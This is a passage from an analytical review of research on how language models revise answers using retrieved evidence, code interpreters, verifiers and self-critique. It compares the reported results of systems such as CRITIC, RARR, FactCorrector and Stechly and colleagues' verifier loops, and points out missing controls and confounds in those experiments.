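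Verify-and-Edit also had a competitor, Ye and Durrett's 2022 *calibrator*, that used the dataset's paragraphs differently. It adjusts the model's confidence in an answer according to how well the explanation for it matches the paragraphs. Like the scorer in the Nyskohus example, it doesn't write anything.

The calibrator did benefit from the paragraphs. Zhao and colleagues report AUC, which is higher when a system's more confident answers are more often right. On HotpotQA, the calibrator raised AUC from 35.0 to 49.0, slightly above the 48.0 that Verify-and-Edit reached with Google. But it could not improve exact match, because it doesn't produce alternative answers. Given the same paragraphs as the calibrator, Verify-and-Edit reached an AUC of 60.9 and raised exact match from 31.2 to 56.8 percent.

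This is close to a direct comparison of the two routes, since the same external knowledge is turned into a number in one case and text in the other. However, it somewhat disadvantages scoring, because the calibrator relies on overlap between the explanation and the paragraphs, and a modern language model reading those paragraphs would be a much better judge. Such a judge could also choose among the five sampled answers, and would sometimes find a correct one that the vote had missed. Pass@5 would give the upper limit on its accuracy in making that choice.

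Fever supplies no paragraphs, so Zhao and colleagues had the calibrator compare each explanation with the claim itself. Accuracy fell from 52.0 to 33.7 percent. The calibrator could change the answer, since Fever has only three labels, but it had no outside information to guide the choice.

### Test sets and missing comparisons

Two of the three test sets were selected so that GPT-3 had answered half the items correctly. For HotpotQA, Ye and Durrett had run an older GPT-3 model on 1,000 questions and drawn 125 that it got right and 125 that it got wrong. For Fever, Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-3 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on 3,000 claims and drew 500 that it judged correctly and 500 that it judged incorrectly. Step-by-step reasoning therefore scores exactly 50.0 percent on the Fever set.

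A test set chosen from the outcomes of one run contains some lucky successes and unlucky failures, so another run will give a different score even if the method hasn't improved. Drawing five chains and taking the most consistent answer raised Fever accuracy from 50.0 to 52.0 percent, a larger gain than any source of evidence added afterwards. I put more weight on the gains of 3.4 to 5.9 points from open retrieval on 2WikiMultihop, because its 1,000 questions are a plain random sample.

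Zhao and colleagues also report an improvement 3.8 times that of ReAct (6.5 points against 1.7), a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and looking things up in Wikipedia. But the ReAct experiments used PaLM rather than GPT-3, Wikipedia rather than Google, and the whole dataset rather than a selected subset. On Fever, ReAct had the larger gain, at 4.2 points against 1.9. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about whether editing a chain after writing it is better than searching while writing it.

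The most serious gap, which Kamoi and colleagues also identified in RARR, is that no condition gives the generator the evidence before it writes its first draft. This matters most for the best result, 56.8 percent, because four short paragraphs would fit easily into the original prompt. Ye and Durrett's older model scored 50 percent on these questions because the test set was constructed to produce that score. They had shortened the paragraphs for prompting experiments, which suggests that the model read them before answering. If so, a stronger model that read them first might do as well as Verify-and-Edit, or better.

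### Editing a finished passage

RARR, which came before Verify-and-Edit, aims to make a passage agree with sources while changing it as little as possible, rather than to produce a better answer. A model generates questions about every checkable aspect of the passage, and the system searches the web for each question and keeps the best snippet. In a second prompt, the model checks whether the passage and the snippet imply the same answer to the question. If they disagree, the model edits the passage in a third prompt; otherwise the passage is left alone. In one of the worked examples in Gao and colleagues' prompts, a passage states that airflow switches between the nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. A snippet gives the interval as about two hours, and the edit changes only the interval.

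Gao and colleagues had human annotators judge what share of sentences the evidence fully supported. Editing with RARR raised that share from 35.4 to 43.4 percent on PaLM's factual answers, from 24.5 to 31.5 percent on its reasoning chains, and from 13.2 to 28.3 percent on dialogue answers by LaMDA, another Google model. The researchers also measured how much of the original text survived, since an editor could score 100 percent on support by replacing the passage with a retrieved document. An earlier editor, EFEC, reached 48.3 percent support on the factual answers but preserved the passage's original intent only 16 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for RARR.

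Gao and colleagues also checked whether the edited texts still gave correct answers. Short answers extracted from the edited factual passages were about 5 percent more accurate than those from the originals. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions that had prompted the reasoning chains fell by up to 2.6 percent, depending on the editor.

They suspect that misleading search results caused some of this drop, but one of their examples suggests another cause, which is that a retrieved fact can be added to the text without changing the conclusion drawn from it. The question is whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five on his fingers. The draft said that he has five fingers and concluded that one hand is enough. RARR found that he has four fingers on each hand and corrected the number, but it left the conclusion unchanged. Verify-and-Edit addresses this with a final step in which the model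 answers again from the edited chain.

### Evidence first, then a request to try again

*Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLM-Augmenter, which uses the user's question to retrieve evidence before ChatGPT writes anything and includes that evidence in the first prompt. A scoring function then measures how much the draft's words overlap with the evidence, and if the overlap is too low, the system prompts ChatGPT for another draft.

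An illustration in the paper shows a helpful message that the evidence contains nothing about a team's number of international titles, but the experiments mostly used a fixed template. In the dialogue tasks, the template was "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again." This is little more than binary feedback and contains no facts. The external knowledge comes from the evidence, which the generator already has when it writes the first draft.

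The results on OTT-QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables and passages, show the two contributions separately. Responses are scored by F1, which combines the share of the response's words that match the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the response includes.

| Condition | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 0.59 |
| With passages from a standard retriever | 2.38 |
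| With linked evidence from several pages | 8.08 |
| With linked evidence and the request to try again | 11.80 |

The evidence accounts for about 7.5 of the 11.2 points gained, and the request for about 3.7. All the scores are low, partly because ChatGPT wrote long responses to questions with short answers. The request raised coverage of the reference answer from 14.8 to 33.9 percent, so the generator had evidently not been making full use of the evidence in its prompt. In the previous section's terms, the evidence informed the generator, and the request, which had almost no content, elicited fuller use of that evidence.

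A second result supports this reading. On customer-service dialogues, Peng and colleagues compared the fixed template with criticism that ChatGPT wrote about its own draft. They measured how much each reply overlapped with the knowledge a human had used to write the reference reply. The overlap was 34.1 without feedback, 37.4 with the template and 37.1 with the written criticism. The criticism gave more detailed suggestions, but with the facts already in the prompt, the extra detail did not increase the overlap. Asking for two drafts and keeping the one with the higher score helped only slightly, much less than the feedback did.

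However, word overlap is a poor measure of truth. After the template message, the replies were 38 percent longer on average, which gave them more room to repeat words from the evidence. Their BLEU score, which measures similarity to the human replies, fell from 4.8 to 3.9. Some of the gain from "generate again" may therefore come from the generator padding its replies with the supplied text.

### Retrieval from the question and retrieval from the draft

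If the generator can get evidence before it writes, searching again after the draft is worthwhile only if the new search finds something the first one missed or gets the generator to use the evidence better. Several recent systems help separate these two benefits.

*RAC* (2024), short for Retrieval Augmented Correction, breaks a finished response into single facts and corrects them one by one. Its retriever searches with the original input rather than the draft. If the generator had no retrieved documents, RAC checks every fact against the documents it retrieves. If the generator had already retrieved documents, most of its facts should be right, so a verification step passes only the false ones to the corrector. In this second case, any improvement has to come from carefully comparing the facts with the same kind of evidence that the generator already had.

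*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) splits a draft response into single claims, writes a Google query for each and retrieves the top three results. A model then estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and a probabilistic graph combines these estimates. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each passage from a reliable source starts at 0.99. Claims that end below 0.5 go into the critique with the passages connected to them, and claims that stay at exactly 0.5 go in as unverified. A language model then rewrites the response, correcting the false claims and leaving out the unverified ones.

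Two of the baselines in this study are close to the controls that the earlier papers lacked. One corrects the response using only the model's own knowledge. The other uses passages retrieved for the question alone and instructs the model to ignore its own knowledge. The table shows the relative gain in precision, averaged over four open models. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, so a rise from 60 to 90 percent would be a relative gain of 0.5.

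| Corrector | Biographies | Reddit explanations | History answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge only | 0.05 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Passages retrieved for the question | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| RAC | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| FactCorrector | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

External evidence had a large effect on correcting the biographies. The average gain was 0.39 with evidence, whether the search started from the question or from the draft, and close to zero without it. Correction without evidence made the text worse for two of the four models. FactCorrector did better than question-based retrieval with two of the models and worse with the other two.

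On the Reddit explanations, the models did nearly as well from memory as with passages retrieved for the question. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included similar material. The test set may also be unusually easy to correct from memory, because half of its responses came from a language model that the researchers had asked to write incorrect answers. The history answers were already about 89 percent accurate or better, so they contained few errors to fix and many correct claims that a revision could damage. Checking individual claims helps with these answers mainly because it leaves the correct claims unchanged.

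Even FactCorrector's small advantages in this table may be inflated. Its published algorithm keeps a revision only if its assessor gives it a higher precision than the previous version, and the same assessor, running on the same language model, produced the scores in the table. This favors FactCorrector over competitors whose outputs are not filtered this way. In a separate check of 30 cases, human annotators judged that FactCorrector had properly corrected 67 percent of the false claims.

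Biographies are also unlikely to show an advantage of searching from the draft, because the question names the person and one search will usually find the right article. An advantage is more likely when the question doesn't name what needs looking up. For example, the question about *Maid Marian and her Merry Men* doesn't mention Tony Robinson, the sitcom's writer. A search for the question's wording would probably find the sitcom, but perhaps not the number of children's books he has published. The draft supplied his name, which made the second search possible.

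The draft can also misdirect the second search. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the question is which show Chelsea Handler appeared on in January 2016 other than *Hello Ross*. The draft wrongly named *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon*, and its next sentence described that show. Verify-and-Edit writes each verifying question from the original question and one sentence of the original draft, so its second question was which talk show Jimmy Fallon hosts, and the answer, though true, was useless. The model still got the final answer right because the search for the first sentence had found the correct show. In a longer chain, an early error could misdirect all the later searches.

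A system can also reach the second fact without a draft. LLM-Augmenter links names in the first batch of evidence to their descriptions, and this linked evidence more than tripled F1 on OTT-QA. However, its top five pieces of evidence contained the answer only about half the time, so a second search guided by a draft could still help considerably.

For questions about a single named subject, I see little sign that searching from the draft finds much that a search from the question would miss. For multi-step questions it plausibly does, but the comparison that would show this is still missing. That comparison would give the generator evidence retrieved using the question before the first draft, then add the same number of new passages in each condition. One condition would find them by searching from the draft, and the other by following links from the question. The amount of evidence has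 to be equal because FactCorrector searches separately for every claim, and a system that searches ten times may find more simply because it searched more.

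## Criticism written with search engines and code interpreters

The systems in the last section all rely on search. CRITIC runs a similar loop with a search engine, a code interpreter or a toxicity scorer. Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without each tool, which helps distinguish tools that supply new information from tools that return what the generator could have worked out itself.

### What each tool adds to the critique

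One model writes both the drafts and the critiques. The question "What's the problem with the above answer?" follows each answer, and a few worked examples show the model how to reply. For a factual question, the model first checks whether the answer is plausible, for example whether it is a name when the question asks for one. It then writes a search query, the system inserts the result directly after the query, and the model continues writing from there. It can run up to seven searches. The critique alternates between the model's text and search results, and the model writes its next answer below it.

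The search tool returns at most 400 characters from the top page. For maths problems, the model writes a Python program, and the interpreter returns either an error message or the program's result. The toxicity scorer is Perspective API, a Google service that rates a text for attributes such as insult and profanity. The system puts the highest rating into a sentence template, producing, for example, "The text has 39% toxicity of insult".

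In one worked case, search supplied a fact that may have been too recent for the model's training data. Asked to name the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, an English county, the model answered Darryl Keen in its draft. Search results showed that Keen had left the post in July 2021 and that Alex Woodman took over that September. The revised answer named both men with their dates. It counted as a failure because the test set's reference answer was still Keen.

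In one case counted as a success, the question asks which screenwriter of the film *Evolution* co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The loop changed the answer from David Diamond to David Weissman, the reference answer. But the retrieved text credits both men with *Evolution*, and they wrote the other film together, so the first answer seems to have been right too. Gou and colleagues checked a sample of HotpotQA answers by hand and traced 49 percent of CRITIC's apparent errors to ambiguous, wrong or outdated reference answers.

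### Removing the search engine

The table shows the change from the first draft to the final answer, in percentage points. The first row averages F1 over three sets of factual questions: AmbigNQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The other rows cover sets of maths word problems.

| Test | ChatGPT, with tool | ChatGPT, without | text-davinci-003, with tool | text-davinci-003, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | +7.7 | +2.3 | +5.6 | 0.0 |
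| GSM8K | +5.7 | +4.5 | +2.1 | −1.8 |
| SVAMP | +1.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| TabMWP | +14.0 | +12.0 | +23.0 | +20.3 |

On factual questions, most of the gain disappears when the model has to write the evidence from memory. The pattern is even clearer in three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, whose scores rose by 6.3 to 10.4 points with search and changed by less than one point without it.

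Search also makes the model much better at judging whether its draft is wrong. When ChatGPT judged whether its own HotpotQA answers were true, it was right 54.0 percent of the time unaided and 76.5 percent of the time after writing a critique using search. On TriviaQA, its unaided judgments were right 83.8 percent of the time, below the 86.4 percent it would have scored by calling every answer true.

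A comparison on HotpotQA suggests that the retrieved facts themselves matter too. One way to rate an answer without tools is to sample 20 answers and count how many agree with it. This separated right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as the search-based critiques did. Yet revision with search reached an F1 of 52.9, compared with 47.0 for a majority vote among ten answers. Since search was no better at judging answers, its higher final score probably came from what the snippets contained.

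CRITIC also tests criticism of an informed first draft more fairly than the systems in the last section do. In one condition, the first draft came from ReAct, which searches while it reasons. Criticism with search then raised average F1 by a further 6.4 points with ChatGPT and 5.1 with text-davinci-003. Kamoi and colleagues class CRITIC's HotpotQA experiment as fair because both the draft and the critique can use the web.

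The results vary widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's ReAct drafts scored 69.8, compared with 79.2 for its drafts without search, so most of the 12-point gain from criticism only closed that gap. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT gained nothing. The best evidence is from AmbigNQ, where searching before the draft added half a point and criticism with search added another 7.4. Even there, showing that the second round of searching was responsible would require running the same condition without the search tool.

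### Removing the interpreter

In mathematics, by contrast, ChatGPT kept 4.5 points of its 5.7-point gain on GSM8K and 12 points of its 14-point gain on TabMWP without the interpreter's feedback. Gou and colleagues withheld the interpreter's output from the model only during revision, and the interpreter still ran every program to obtain the answer. The experiment therefore tests whether seeing the output helps the model revise, not whether having a machine do the arithmetic helps.

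Their breakdown of ChatGPT's errors on GSM8K shows why seeing the result adds so little. Of 1,319 first programs, 363 gave a wrong answer, but only 21 of those had a syntax or runtime error. Another 61 produced an unreasonable value, such as a negative number of objects. The remaining 281 ran normally and returned a plausible number, so the interpreter's output didn't reveal the mistake, which was usually that the model had misread the question or left out a condition.

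| First program | Number wrong | Number corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong value | 281 | 75 |
| Unreasonable value | 61 | 35 |
| Syntax or runtime error | 21 | 7 |

The loop also spoiled 41 programs that had been right, leaving a net gain of 76, or 5.8 points.

The output is most useful when it shows a sign of an error. One problem asks how many guests would make two venues cost the same, if one charges 200 dollars plus 5 dollars per guest for food and the other charges 25 dollars per guest. A program divided 200 by 30 and returned 6.67. The model noted that the number of guests should be an integer and rewrote the calculation to get the right answer, 10. The interpreter's output contained no information about venues or food, and the model could have done the division itself.

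Another case suggests where the gains without feedback come from. The problem asks what percentage of a dance class takes hip-hop if 20 percent take contemporary dance, 25 percent of the remainder take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The first program subtracted both percentages from 100 and returned 55. In its critique, the model wrongly judged the code correct, but it then wrote a new program that returned the right answer, 60. The correction can't have come from the critique, since the model had found no error there.

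The critique may help by giving the model room to reason, whatever its verdict, because the first draft is a bare program while the second follows several sentences of discussion about the problem. The second prompt also contains extra worked examples, and the revisions are sampled randomly while the first drafts are not. A placebo critique of similar length would help separate these explanations.

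The interpreter therefore adds less when the generator can anticipate its output. Text-davinci-003 was apparently less able to do this on GSM8K, where it gained 2.1 points with the interpreter's feedback and lost 1.8 without it. (An appendix to the paper gives the gain as 1.1.) A model could not have anticipated the search result about the new fire officer by reasoning alone.

The toxicity experiment is the third in which tools improved the results, but it is poor evidence that the critique's content helped. With ratings from Perspective API, the chance that at least one of 25 ChatGPT continuations scored above 50 percent toxicity fell from 19.2 to 4.0 percent, whereas with ChatGPT's own ratings it rose to 22.3 percent. But Perspective API also graded the final texts, and the loop stopped once its toxicity rating fell below 10 percent. Resampling without a critique until the rating was low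 enough might have worked about as well.

### Revision with no outside feedback

Without its tool, CRITIC does what Huang and colleagues call *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer with no outside feedback. In their 2023 tests, this usually lowered accuracy. After two rounds, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 from 75.9 to 74.7. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong options seem relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

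Earlier studies had reported large gains, but in the oracle setting, where GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA. Replacing rejected answers with random guesses would do nearly as well, scoring about 88 percent. Each question has five options, so two guesses among the four left after a rejection would fix half of the errors.

Huang and colleagues found a different problem in a study where the text had to include certain words. The prompt for the first draft was less informative than the prompt for the revision. When they improved the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2 percent.

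In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues surveyed this literature and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves from their own prompted feedback in general tasks. They concluded that the difficulty was in producing the feedback, since models could usually revise well when it was reliable. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. They also found that training a model on a large set of corrections could work.

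Gou and colleagues' maths results with ChatGPT only partly fit this pattern. Their loop gained 4.5 points on GSM8K even without tools, whereas Huang and colleagues measured a small loss on the same benchmark for a model of the same family. This may be because Huang and colleagues asked their model to revise worked reasoning, while Gou and colleagues asked theirs to revise a program it had written without worked reasoning.

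All of these models are now old. Current reasoning models deliberate at length in writing before answering and often check their work as they go, so their first answer already includes some self-correction. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes such models and asks them for an explicit revision after that deliberation. The paper acknowledges that this design doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning training. A model could gain nothing from the revision because it had already found its mistakes while deliberating.

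*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) makes self-correction easier for small models, some of them reasoning models, by giving them the correct answer. It argues that a model that can't find and repair its errors even with the answer is unlikely to do so without it. The study also found that accuracy during self-correction falls once reasoning passes a certain length. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning causes errors, because models may write more when a problem is hard. Results for small models are also weak evidence about the largest ones.

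Improvement with a tool can't fill this gap in the evidence because, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out, gains from external feedback don't necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. Reasoning training has probably made the interpreter's feedback less necessary on school maths, because the older models could already nearly manage without it there. There is no similar reason to expect such training to replace search for facts that a model never learned.

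### Revision against selection by the correct answer

Gou and colleagues also compared the version of CRITIC that revises only wrong drafts with oracle best-of-N reranking. For reranking, the model wrote N answers from scratch, and the system kept the one that scored highest against the reference.

Revision beat reranking by an average of 4.5 points of exact match with text-davinci-003 and 3.3 with ChatGPT. Gou and colleagues conclude that critiques locate errors and also provide suggestions and evidence for the next draft. The results for individual test sets are less consistent. The table shows the exact-match score for revision minus the score for reranking.

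| Generator | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | +6.2 | +4.6 | +2.8 |
| ChatGPT | +8.7 | −1.1 | +2.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | +5.6 | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | +8.8 | −15.5 | −3.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | +7.5 | −2.0 | −4.7 |

With ChatGPT on TriviaQA, reranking scored 82.0 and revision 80.9. With the LLaMA-2 models, reranking scored higher in five of the six comparisons on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Revision scored higher in all five comparisons on AmbigNQ. One explanation is that the TriviaQA answers were more often stored in the models' weights and could be recovered by sampling. The 13-billion-parameter model got 51.5 percent of the TriviaQA questions right on its first draft, and 75.0 percent when the reference answer was used to pick its best sample.

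Several things differ between the two conditions besides the critique:

- **The number of drafts.** Gou and colleagues give the number of samples only as n. They use the same letter for the number of revision rounds, which they limit to three for factual questions. If n is three in both conditions, revision has up to four drafts, counting the first one, and reranking has three.
- **Access to search.** The reviser could search the web, while the model that wrote the new samples could not.
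- **Variety.** The sampler chose only among the most probable tokens that together made up half of the probability. This keeps samples similar to one another and so makes resampling less effective.

The difference in search access matters most. One side of the comparison had both search results and a written critique, and the other had neither, so the comparison can't show whether the critique was necessary. A model that sampled its answers with the same snippets in its prompt might have done just as well. On the other hand, choosing by exact match slightly favors reranking, because it can select an answer whose wording happens to match the reference.

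### Tool results that only reject drafts

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, use tools purely for selection. A small language model writes 64 solutions to a maths problem. For each one, the model writes a Python program that checks the solution, and the interpreter's verdict becomes a filter f of 0 or 1. A reward model supplies a score r, and the system chooses the solution with the highest value of

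f(x, y) × r(x, y),

where x is the problem and y the solution. In the main experiments, it also adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer.

Suppose the problem is to add 237 and 321 apples, and a draft gives 568. The checking program computes 558, compares it with 568 and prints "False". The system passes only this rejection to the generator, whereas in CRITIC the computed value would enter the generator's context.

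This discarded information matters less than one might expect when some of the 64 drafts are right. On 500 competition-style maths problems, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family with the filter outperformed an eight-billion-parameter one that answered each problem once. Adding the filter to a one-billion-parameter verifier also worked better than replacing that verifier with an eight-billion-parameter one. The filter helped on problems of moderate difficulty but not on the hardest level, where correct drafts are probably rarer.

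Kang and colleagues analyse a simple case in which half of all drafts are right. Let p be the chance that the verifier rejects a wrong draft and q the chance that it accepts a right one. As the number of drafts grows, the chance that the chosen one is right approaches

q / (q + 1 − p).

When q is 0.9, raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 raises this limit from 82 to 95 percent. The analysis holds q fixed, but a real filter also rejects some correct solutions. In one test, the share of the verifier's accepted solutions that were correct rose from 62 to 77 percent, while the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 78 to 74 percent. Kang and colleagues note that their filter can't recover the correct solutions it rejects.

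Their work also shows that a code interpreter helps some models more than others. They asked models to check sums and differences of three to ten three-digit numbers. A one-billion-parameter model became much less accurate as the calculations grew longer, while a three-billion-parameter model stayed fairly steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of its disadvantage. For a model that can't do long calculations reliably, the interpreter's result is nearly as much outside information as a retrieved fact.

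The paper supports this with a proof about checking sums of numbers below M. Without a tool, a near-perfect checker must store an amount of information about its training examples that grows as M³, while a checker with a tool needs to store none. The proof treats every sum as a separate fact to memorise. A model that had learned to carry digits would need to store far less, so the experiment is better evidence.

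The same filter can check facts. For questions on health, economics and history, the system retrieves three Wikipedia abstracts, and the model rejects any solution containing a claim they contradict. The results were unstable with these abstracts and much better with reference documents written by GPT-4o. As with the scorer in the Nyskohus example, none of the retrieved facts reach the generator.

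### Replacing the feedback and keeping the questions

Replacing the feedback while leaving the rest of the loop unchanged tests its content more directly. *Think2Listen* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about sound recordings. Its system pairs a text-only language model, the actor, with a model that can process audio. The actor first receives a written description of the recording. It can then ask up to four questions, such as how a speaker pronounces a certain word, and the audio model processes the recording again and replies in text.

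For questions the system had answered wrongly, Wang and colleagues regenerated the description and the replies with a different audio model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human listeners confirmed that the new replies matched the recordings. The actor and its recorded questions stayed the same, and the actor could not ask new ones. As a control, the same actor answered again with the original feedback.

| Test set | Corrected with the original feedback | Corrected with verified feedback |
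|---|---|---|
| MMAR (multi-step audio reasoning) | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| MMAU test-mini (general audio understanding) | 4.2% | 37.5% |

The control largely rules out a retry effect, so the corrections must come from the new text. The samples are probably small, since the percentages fit 12 of 31 failures on MMAR and 9 of 24 on MMAU.

It is less certain that accuracy made the new text better. The test includes only cases where the original feedback had ended in a wrong answer, so even a fresh, unchecked reply from the original audio model would probably have corrected some of them. Gemini's replies may also have been more detailed, or may have come close to stating the answer. Because the test leaves out questions the system had answered correctly, it can't show how many of those answers the new feedback would have made wrong.

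Another experiment in the paper gave both conditions equal access to the tool, unlike CRITIC's comparison with reranking. In one condition, an untrained actor generated its own questions about the recording. In the other, the audio model generated the same number of independent descriptions, and the final answer came from a vote over the actor's responses to them. On 200 questions from each test set, the first condition scored 58.0 percent against 56.0 on MMAR, and 73.5 against 67.5 on MMAU. Targeted text therefore seems to have had some advantage over repeated general descriptions, though the difference on MMAR is only four questions.

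Text still conveys only limited information about sound. On the full MMAR test, the untrained actor scored 60.0 percent, while the audio model scored 66.1 percent when it answered the questions directly. The actor overtook the audio model, with 69.3 percent, only after training in what to ask and how to use the replies.

Even with verified feedback, 61.8 percent of the failures remained. Some of the actor's questions may have missed the relevant sound, and accurate replies could not correct that because the experiment kept the questions fixed. In other cases the actor may have had the evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion. A stronger actor does somewhat better at one or both. With the same audio model and the same limit on questions, GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest reasoning setting got 76 of 100 questions right on MMAR and 79 of 100 on MMAU, compared with 69 and 76 for the trained actor.

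## Changing how much a reliable checker says

In their audio experiment, Wang and colleagues made a tool's replies more accurate. In their 2024 study of GPT-4, Stechly and colleagues kept every reply accurate and varied how much information it contained. They used 100 puzzles of each of four kinds:

- Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring, in which the player colours a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour.
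- Blocksworld, in which the player lists the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another.
- Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but disguises the names, so that a move becomes something like "succumb object a".

A sound verifier checks each answer. Game of 24 uses an algebra program, graph colouring uses a short script that examines every connection, and both kinds of Blocksworld use a plan validator called VAL. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4 receives a message and tries again, with all its earlier answers and the messages about them in its prompt. The loop ends when the verifier accepts an answer or after 15 rounds.

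The shortest message says only that the answer is wrong. A longer one also identifies the first error, such as two connected points with the same colour or a move that the rules forbid, and the longest lists every error. For comparison, Stechly and colleagues also tested resampling, in which GPT-4 received the original prompt each time, with no history, and the verifier picked out any correct answer. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

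| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Majority vote among 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Resampling, 15 answers | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Resampling, 25 answers | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| "Wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| First error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| All errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and they see the language model mainly as a source of ideas. Without a verifier, a majority vote over 15 guesses was hardly better than a single guess, which supports their conclusion that the verifier matters.

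### Sampling as an alternative to criticism

With a sound verifier, accuracy equals pass@k, so extra drafts can only help. Resampling also adds little text for GPT-4 to read, because it repeats one short prompt. In the feedback loop, each prompt contains all the earlier answers, so the total text GPT-4 reads grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. With 25 samples, resampling outscored every feedback condition except on Blocksworld.

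On Game of 24, Stechly and colleagues increased the number of samples to 150 and reached 70 percent. Tree of Thoughts, which searches through partial solutions, had reached 74 percent on the same puzzles at about the same cost.

The argument depends on the verifier being sound. When GPT-4 checked and criticised its own answers, it solved 3 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles, 2 percent of the graph colourings and none of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles. It did better than a single answer only on Blocksworld, where it solved 55 percent. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so a loop with GPT-4 as verifier would usually discard a correct answer and carry on. On Game of 24, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving a verdict raised its accuracy as a verifier from 87 to 98.8 percent, and the loop's score rose from 3 to 32 percent.

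### The exception in Blocksworld

The Blocksworld results don't fit the conclusion that guesses and a verifier are enough. Adding the first error to the message raised the score from 60 to 87 percent, so the message's content had a large effect. With first-error messages, GPT-4 also solved at least 15 puzzles that it had failed to solve in 25 samples. Stechly and colleagues say the three levels of feedback differ very little, which is true of the other domains but not of Blocksworld.

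The results in the other domains don't rule out an effect of content, either. With 100 puzzles per condition, the difference between two scores near 40 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 13 points either way, if we treat the conditions as independent. In graph colouring, first-error messages scored one point lower than "wrong" alone, so the data are compatible with a true benefit of up to 12 points or a similar amount of harm. In Blocksworld, the 27-point difference has a margin of about 12 points, so it is clearly not due to chance.

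Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) did not find this effect in a smaller, earlier experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, which also tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld with VAL. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 puzzles with right-or-wrong messages, and 43 whether the messages gave the first error or all errors. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that detail made little difference, and a gap of six puzzles could be chance. But detailed messages also shortened the loop, from an average of 5.4 steps to 4.2 with the first error and 4.4 with all errors.

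They ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, where it nearly always picks the most probable token. The resampling in the 2024 study used temperature 1, which gives more varied drafts. If that study's feedback conditions also ran at temperature 0, the difference in temperature could explain why "wrong" alone did worse than resampling on Blocksworld (60 percent against 68 percent). It can't explain the gap between "wrong" alone and feedback that gives the first error, because both would have run at the same temperature.

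The first-error message in Blocksworld identifies the forbidden move and the condition it violates, for example that another block is on top of the one GPT-4 tried to pick up. The repair is often obvious, in this case moving the top block first. In Mystery Blocksworld, the messages contain the same logical information under disguised names, yet GPT-4 solved only 8 percent of the puzzles with them. This suggests that the ordinary messages worked by eliciting GPT-4's existing knowledge about stacking. But GPT-4 did so badly on the disguised puzzles in every condition that a small benefit from the messages would be hard to detect.

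### Accurate and inaccurate critiques of graph colourings

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), another forerunner, contains something close to a placebo test. GPT-4 wrote the critiques, but a sound verifier decided when to stop. The system solved 40 percent of the graph colourings, about the same as with accurate messages, even though GPT-4's critiques were mostly false. In a separate test, its explanations of what was wrong were correct only about a quarter of the time, and it often invented connections between points of the same colour.

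Stechly and colleagues tested whether accurate messages did no better because GPT-4 ignored them. They counted how often a connection named as wrong had two different colours in the next answer. The rate was 94 percent both when the message named one real error and when it falsely named a correct connection. They conclude that GPT-4 follows corrections whether they are true or false.

The 94 percent figure for false messages is weak evidence of this. A correct connection already has two different colours, so it may pass the test even if GPT-4 ignores the message. In a sample of GPT-4's colourings, about 10 percent of connections were wrong, so a random connection would pass about 90 percent of the time. The figure for true messages is more informative, but it lacks a comparison with how often GPT-4 fixes the same error when told only "wrong".

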